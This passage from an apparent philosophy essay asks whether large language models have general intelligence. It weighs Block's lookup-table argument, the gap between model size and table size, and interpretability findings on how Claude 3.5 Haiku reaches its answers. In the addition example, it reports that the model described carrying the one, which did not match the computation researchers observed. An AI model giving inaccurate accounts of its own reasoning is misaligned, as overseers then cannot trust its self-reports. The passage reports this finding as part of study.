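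Maudlin brought the table into the debate about LLMs in February 2026, in his comments on Chen and colleagues. He argued that their task-based definition of general intelligence fails at once, because a large enough table could handle any task that uses a keyboard, and nobody would call it "in the least intelligent". He acknowledged the objection that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but called it beside the point. Once we know that an unintelligent system could behave in the right way, he argued, how large it has to be is still an open question. He added that LLMs prove such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

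Maudlin is right that a definition in terms of tasks alone counts the table as intelligent. But his last claim, that LLMs are an example of an unintelligent system that gives good answers, assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The size of the table also matters more than he allows. He wants judgements of intelligence to take account of everything we know, and we know that no machine anyone tests could be a complete table, so something else must explain its answers.

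### What happens inside an LLM

An LLM is too small to be a table of conversations. At 16 bits for each parameter, LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, or 6.5 × 10¹² bits. A table with an entry for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences would need at least 10¹⁵ bits, about 150 times as many, even if every reply were a single yes or no. That table would cover only the first line of a conversation. To reply sensibly to most of what people type, the model has to use regularities that many sentences share.

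This still leaves many possibilities between a table and a mind. Block foresaw one, a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small set of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA. ELIZA responded to key words, so any mention of a father might produce the question "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block thought such a machine might do as well as most people in a long and boring test without being any smarter than the table. A model's size can't rule out that it is a very large bag of tricks, so researchers have to look inside it to find out.

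*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, arrived at particular answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared inside the network before it answered "Austin". They replaced that activity with activity representing California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply stored "Austin" as the answer to that question, there would have been no intermediate step to replace.

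They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The second set contained something like a small memorised table of single-digit sums. Schools don't teach addition this way, although people who use the school method also know the single-digit sums by heart. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is the school method and not what they had observed. An LLM's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of the computation behind its answer.

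The study is good evidence that an LLM can combine facts in steps and get a right answer by a method of its own, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. The researchers said their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They work for a company that sells the model, and they studied a few short tasks. A sceptic could also describe each mechanism they found as another narrow trick. Mondorf and colleagues found similar activity across puzzles with the same operation, which hints at something more general if the model uses that activity.

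### The missing premise

Agüera y Arcas doesn't need to show that every conceivable machine with good answers is intelligent, which Block's table would refute. He doesn't need to show that LLMs compute as brains do, or that they are conscious. A weaker premise would be enough to make his argument a good one:

1. General intelligence consists in general problem-solving computation, in any material.
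2. LLMs do well on nearly all the kinds of test that people pass, including problems that are new to them.
3. The best explanation of such broad success on new problems is general problem-solving computation.
4. So LLMs probably have general intelligence.

General problem-solving here means using methods that work on many kinds of problem, including kinds the system has not practised. The third premise is the added one, and with it the argument supports only a probable conclusion, because the best available explanation can still be wrong. The second premise also needs the words "new to them", which are missing from the claim that few tests remain. A model could pass every existing test because its developers had trained it on similar questions, and then the third premise would not apply.

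Block could accept this version of the argument, because he thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if the machine had general ways of learning and solving problems. Searle would reject the first premise if intelligence requires understanding. Maudlin could accept the argument's form but would expect the third premise to take account of how engineers built LLMs.

One alternative to general problem-solving is that a model has memorised the answers. The size of LLMs rules this out for most of what they do, and memorisation can't explain GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 games that its developers had no chance to practise on. Another is narrow skill from long practice on similar problems. This is a serious alternative, because a tiny network that Mondorf and colleagues trained on their own puzzles succeeded on them. But that network could do nothing else, so narrow practice explains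 success on one benchmark better than success on many unrelated ones.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that a model has a very large collection of narrow methods, which together happen to cover most of what testers ask. This would look much like general intelligence until someone set a problem that none of the methods fitted. As problems become less like those in its training, a model with general methods should get worse gradually, if at all, while a model with narrow methods should fail abruptly once none of them fits.

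In the few experiments that changed how a problem looks but not its logic, the models did worse but kept most of their ability. GPT-5.2 was tested on the ARC puzzles with symbols in place of digits, and GPT-5.6 Sol on the games redrawn in three dimensions. This is hard to explain if the models relied entirely on how the problems usually look. But a system with fully general methods should have lost little or nothing, unless people would lose as much, which neither experiment tested.
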